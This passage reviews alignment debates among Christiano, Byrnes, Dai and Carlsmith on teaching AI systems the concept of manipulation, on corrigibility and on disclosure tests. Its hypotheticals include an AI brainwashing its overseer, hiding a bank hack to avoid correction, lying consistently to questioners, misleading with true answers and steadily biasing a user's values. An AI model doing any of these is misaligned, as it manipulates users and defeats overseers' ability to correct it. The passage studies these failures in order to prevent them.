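Christiano says his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. For other situations, he says he would rely on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. Adversarial training helps with failures the developers can both find and recognise.

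### Predicting what people would say

A system that predicts people well might not need to ask them about each new case. It could predict whether they would call its plan manipulation, and act accordingly. This might work even if its own concepts were very different from ours. For example, a system that modelled the world as quantum fields could still predict which sounds a person would make in reply to a question.

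While people are answering, developers can compare the predictions with real replies, but many different rules would predict those replies equally well. One rule might predict what a person thinks about the case, and another might predict which answer will appear in a file. The two give the same predictions as long as someone thinks about each case and records an honest answer. When the system acts alone, nobody answers, so it has to imagine who is answering, what they know, how it puts the question and how long they have to think. Armstrong's gas detectors raise the same difficulty, because after training the reading can stop matching what it is meant to measure.

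Developers could check a random sample of the system's predictions by asking real people. This would catch many errors, but only in cases that people can understand. As with the surgeon's patient, correctly predicting that someone would permit something does not mean they have permitted it.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) examines a related proposal from Christiano and Demski, in which an AI system judges its plans by what its overseer thinks of them now. A system that instead tries to earn a high rating from her may do so by brainwashing her. Under the proposal, the system will reject that plan, because she doesn't currently want it to brainwash her.

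Byrnes sees two obstacles. A capable system might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation would have to stand in for the overseer, and its judgments may differ from hers. The system may also have ideas she has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of her would not understand them either.

Byrnes still thinks something like this happens in people. Suppose Alex is proud of being honest, partly because he admires Hugh and believes Hugh values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he tends to reject it, even if he is sure it would work. Byrnes doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe design. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Alex's motive, for example, depends only on what he believes about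 Hugh, who may not in fact care about honesty.

### Learning from small questions

Even a system willing to learn from people may have trouble doing so safely. Christiano proposed that a system break a hard task into small pieces that an overseer, or an AI system trained to imitate her, could handle. Small pieces are safer because a long, complicated input might contain something that corrupts her judgement, such as a very persuasive bad argument.

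Wei Dai objects in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that splitting a task into small pieces may also lose knowledge the system needs. A translator can use much of what she knows only when she sees a whole sentence in context, and she could not write that knowledge down as rules. Dai suspects that helping people while leaving them in control depends on similar knowledge. When he tries to do this himself, he builds a picture of the other person and uses it to interpret the request. He then weighs the request against the person's values and the need to leave that person in charge, but he cannot fully explain how he does any of this.

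The care-home case shows what might be missed when each overseer checks only one thing. One checks whether the assistant's opening sentence is true, another whether it is relevant, and a third whether the woman will understand it. All three approve the sentence, but none is in a position to notice that the assistant chose it because of the decision it would produce.

Dai thinks the same dilemma would return if a system learned the concept from books, recordings and conversations with people outside the project. If the system shows these people large and complicated cases, it may corrupt their judgement and then learn the corrupted version, but it won't learn enough by showing them only small pieces. He sees no clear way to learn corrigibility safely, though he hasn't proved that there is none.

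Christiano replied that many of the failures that worried Dai were failures of competence. Suppose a user asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into a bank without realising that the user would disapprove. Christiano would call this a mistake that he would expect a competent system to avoid. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to stop it. It is easier to train a system not to undermine correction than to train it never to misjudge what someone wants.

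He also distinguished two questions a system might ask itself. If it asks "What is best according to these values?", it treats its guess about a person's values as final. If it asks "What should I do, given that this is my best guess about her values?", it has a reason to find out more and to leave her able to correct it.

The distinction between mistakes and incorrigibility works well in the bank case, because the system's owner can discover the hacking and object. But a mistake about manipulation may make people less likely to object. A system that wrongly counts gradual flattery as friendly conversation could make its overseer less critical without intending to escape correction.

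### Three limits on asking

Carlsmith thinks a system that is safe in other respects can often ask people when it is unsure about a philosophical question. For manipulation, however, he gives three reasons why asking may not be enough.

People may not understand the case they are asked about. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligent system deciding whether it may interact with someone through a million bots and a highly complex data structure. If it can't explain the plan to its overseer, the overseer's approval means little, as with the ants and the anteater farms. But forbidding every plan the overseer can't understand would also rule out helpful ones, such as the antifungal the ants needed.

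An assistant may also have no time to consult a person while a user waits for a reply, even if there are enough reviewers. Suppose it has a million conversations a day and refers one in a thousand to a human reviewer. At five minutes each, the referrals would take about 83 hours, which roughly ten reviewers could manage in a working day. And because the assistant would choose which conversations to refer, it would never refer a manipulative plan that it mistook for ordinary advice.

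The last reason is that the system's wording may determine the answer. If the care-home assistant said to the woman, "I would like to begin with the most serious risk. Is that all right?", she would say yes. If it said, "If I begin with the risk of a fall, you will choose the care home. Is that all right?", she would say no, though both descriptions are true. The assistant is asking whether it may choose words for their effect, but the words it chooses for that question also affect her answer.

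Two precautions would reduce the assistant's control over the answer. A person could write standard questions in advance, just as the hospital could fix a time for requesting consent, and reviewers could see several descriptions of each case. But if the woman says yes to one fair description and no to another, she may not have a settled view for the assistant to discover.

Deference also leaves the judgement to people. A system that always follows its overseers is only as good in hard cases as they are, and it makes their mistakes much more consequential. Developers can limit the damage by keeping a system to a narrow field or restricting what it can do. That is harder for a system that must understand people well enough to help them, because the same understanding makes it persuasive.

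### Human-like philosophy

Where asking people fails, Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend concepts themselves, in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like philosophy". Philosophers already do something similar when they test an account of knowledge against the case of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, or ask what a moral principle implies for an unusual case. Carlsmith sees this as generalising out of distribution, with existing judgements as the training data.

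Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no single right way to extend a concept, as he argues about experiments on pigs. Teaching a system this kind of philosophy may therefore be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same results. Armstrong's programme has much the same aim, but he hopes for an explicit mechanism, whereas Carlsmith relies mainly on training and evaluation.

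The task requires a system to have both the capability to reason in ways people would endorse and the disposition to reason that way when it acts. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, because a system that surpasses people at everything will also surpass them at philosophy. But developers will want help from systems that are not yet superintelligent, and those systems may be good at engineering long before they are good at philosophy.

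Carlsmith considers disposition the main challenge, since a system can know how people would extend "manipulation" without extending it that way itself. He also points out that language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in their training. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that human concepts will shape their motives.

Carlsmith compares the problem to getting good work from AI systems on other questions that experiments can't easily settle, such as long-range forecasts and arguments about whether a new system is safe. Philosophy might be harder for two reasons. First, if forecasting has an objectively good method, a system may learn it from many kinds of training, but the same training might not teach it a way of doing philosophy peculiar to humans. Carlsmith is not sure how much difference this makes. Second, researchers can grade short-range forecasts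 and check safety arguments about systems where little is at stake, but they have no such checks in ethics.

A developer who encourages a system to reason about its concepts has to accept some risk that it will end up rejecting them. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a system that starts out committed to honesty, decides after further reflection that the commitment was misguided, and begins to deceive people.

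### Why manipulation cannot wait

Carlsmith would postpone many philosophical questions. People don't have to settle now how to govern space colonies, or even know which procedure would eventually settle it. They could first build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and use them for research that doesn't require a very human outlook. Those systems could then help build others with more human-like concepts, or help enhance human thinking, including by copying human brains in software.

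This plan doesn't work for manipulation, because the researchers would already be talking to systems that could manipulate them. If a laboratory asked an AI system to design a better test for manipulation, the system might explain its design so persuasively that the researchers missed a flaw. They would then use the test to train the next system, and if that system went wrong, they might not see why. The first system must already have a good concept of manipulation before researchers can rely on its help in improving that concept.

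The requirement is also stricter for manipulation than for most concepts. Carlsmith generally tolerates some difference between a system's concepts and people's, as with "schmonesty". He calls a slightly inhuman way of extending a concept "schmilosophy", and thinks it could also be safe if it led to acceptable behaviour in the cases that matter. But small differences in the concept or in how it is extended can change the verdict in borderline cases, and he believes some borderline cases of manipulation have catastrophic stakes.

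One commenter replied that a world in which this example is a real problem would be "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether Carlsmith thought a pause in AI development would be best but impossible. The objection has some force, because besides improving the philosophy, people could choose not to build a system that can control their responses.

### How a developer might teach it

Carlsmith suggests starting with examples of good philosophical reasoning, preferably from practice rather than academic papers. For manipulation, developers might collect cases where a doctor, negotiator or teacher has to decide on the spot how far to influence someone. He would also train related skills, such as legal analysis, calibrated forecasting and sensitivity to language and narrative. People can often recognise good reasoning they could not have produced, so expert evaluators could help a system reason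 somewhat better than the best human examples.

To go further, developers would need scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising work that people could not reliably judge alone, such as having another AI system criticise it. Researchers could also observe what systems conclude when allowed to reflect on their principles, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting. They could use transparency tools, which partly reveal a system's internal reasoning, to check whether it reached an acceptable answer for an acceptable reason. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will speed up all of this work.

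Wei Dai challenges most of these methods in a comment on the essay. He doubts that current techniques can overcome slow, expensive feedback from people and the lack of any final standard. If AI systems overtake people in most fields but remain poor or distorted philosophers, he thinks it may be too late to stop. Carlsmith's partial answer is that AI assistants could make feedback cheaper and quicker, and developers could invest early in philosophical ability. Neither measure supplies a final standard, since many quick evaluations can share the same mistake.

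Dai also argues that human evaluations are not safe against superhuman optimisation. A system that searches for the argument its evaluators will rate most highly may find one that exploits their weaknesses. This is the same selection problem as in the example of 10,000 plans, except that the payoff is an evaluator's approval. Transparency tools could help evaluators see that the system chose an argument for its effect on them. Scalable oversight could help if an AI critic exposed the weakness, but Dai finds public results from such methods underwhelming and expects special difficulties in philosophy. A critic can point to a mistake in a proof, but if it objects that an argument gives too much weight to someone's autonomy, the evaluator must still decide how much weight is right.

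Dai also worries that a system may look philosophically competent without having learned everything that matters. Carlsmith's contained experiments address this worry, because researchers could see how a system reasons about cases unlike the examples it learned from. They cannot include every case, but they could expose shallow imitation. Dai later added that AI systems might recognise that they were bad at philosophy and understand what that implied for the pace of AI development. He thought they would probably lack this ability by default, but that it might be somewhat easier to instil than philosophical competence.

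Dai's last objection is that people's philosophical traditions conflict, so many of them must be wrong. Developers can impose their own tradition on everyone else, or have AI systems reproduce the full range of traditions or some compromise between them, but Dai finds none of these options acceptable. Carlsmith treats this as part of the question of whom a system should be aligned to, and his methods could in principle serve whichever people a developer chose. That answers the technical part of the objection but doesn't explain what would give developers the right to choose.

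For manipulation, a developer could avoid some of the conflict by letting each user's standards govern how the assistant influences them. A user who enjoys blunt argument could have it, and another could ask the assistant never to argue for a conclusion. But users' choices also affect others. The woman's father, for example, has an interest in how the assistant influences her, and he isn't in the conversation.

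Another commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, because philosophers dispute the method. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way. A developer still has to give training examples and grade the results, and doing so will favour some method.

### Could the system disclose its influence?

Developers who cannot wait for better philosophy might tell an assistant to avoid any influence it would be unwilling to explain to the person concerned. This practical test uses the everyday idea that manipulators have something to hide, and it does not require a baseline or a formula.

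Christiano defended a similar idea in the comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). Armstrong had argued that if a system could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation, nobody could complete a list of incorrigible behaviours. Christiano replied that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. He said that if asked whether he wanted an AI to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no.

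He proposed asking the system what it is trying to achieve. If it truthfully answers that it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and it would need an increasingly elaborate set of lies to stay consistent. He hoped this would replace a blurry distinction with a clear one between a system that answers openly and one that works hard to keep its overseer from understanding.

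Like a ban on covert influence, the test gives good results for the man writing his will, because explaining the slanted comparison or the conditioning would spoil their effect. Armstrong was less impressed with the test, because a system can mislead people with true answers. For example, if asked about its aim, the assistant could say that it was helping the man write his will as well as possible, as its instructions required.

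Developers therefore have to specify what the assistant should be willing to disclose, and this must include more than its general aim. In the hospital case, it would have to tell the manager that it began with the money because this made approval more likely, and show her the other predictions. It would still have to choose how to present the disclosure.

It also matters whether the assistant discloses its influence or only judges that it could. An assistant convinced that it was helping the man might be sincerely willing to explain everything and never do so. Disclosure gives him a chance to object, but an assistant that explained every choice of words would be tiresome to use. A developer might require disclosure only for important decisions and let users ask for it at other times.

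### When people's judgement changes

Wei Dai gave an example that passes the disclosure test. An AI system honestly tells a user that he should probably care about something he currently doesn't, and offers to explain the main arguments on both sides. He agrees. But the system overrates certain kinds of argument, and when it makes them easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. The user asks questions, gets honest answers, and ends up with a mistaken view.

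If a system shapes a user's view and then defers to him, it defers to the view it gave him. Dai asked whether a corrigible system should follow the user as he was at the start or as he is now. Christiano said it must follow the current user, because otherwise the basin of attraction disappears. Dai answered that the basin itself can then move. Even small errors about how someone wants his values to change could add up, with nothing to pull him back.

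Suppose the man writing his will plans to leave 20 per cent of his savings to animals, and would refuse any conversation he expected to change this by more than 2 percentage points. Each week he has a conversation with the assistant that raises it by 1 point. After a year he plans to leave them 72 per cent, although he would have approved of every conversation beforehand. The assistant needn't have planned this, because a slight but constant bias is enough. If its errors were random, with each conversation equally likely to move him 1 point either way, he would typically end the year only about 7 points from where he started.

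If the assistant compared each proposal with his original view, it would have to stop after two weeks, even if he was learning something and wanted to continue. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that a system should serve what people would have wanted if it had not intentionally altered them. That rules out a deliberate campaign, but it doesn't clearly rule out the biased teacher, who changes the man's mind without intending to mislead him.

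Christiano accepted that people might reach wrong moral conclusions with an AI system's help, as they do without it. He wanted the system to help them change their minds in the way they want, and to be careful about irreversible decisions. He also suggested that over recent centuries, schooling, changes in work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they would not endorse. Dai replied that he wanted the system's competence in philosophy to keep up with its competence in science and persuasion, not a system that never made moral errors. They agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't solve this problem, but Christiano considered it much less urgent.

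Byrnes gives a reason to take it more seriously in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, where he argues that people's goals are not fully determined to begin with. The man may have had no settled view about animals for the assistant to preserve. If so, his approval at the end of the year is weak evidence that the assistant helped him, because the conversations also shaped the standards he judges it by.

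Developers could at least look for such changes. They could ask users to record their views before and after a long series of conversations, and compare the results with those of similar people who had not used the system. A difference between the groups would reveal that the system had steadily pushed users' views in one direction, even if no individual had noticed. It would not show whether the users had been misled or had learned something. People who had talked to the system for a year might also judge which had happened differently from people who had not.
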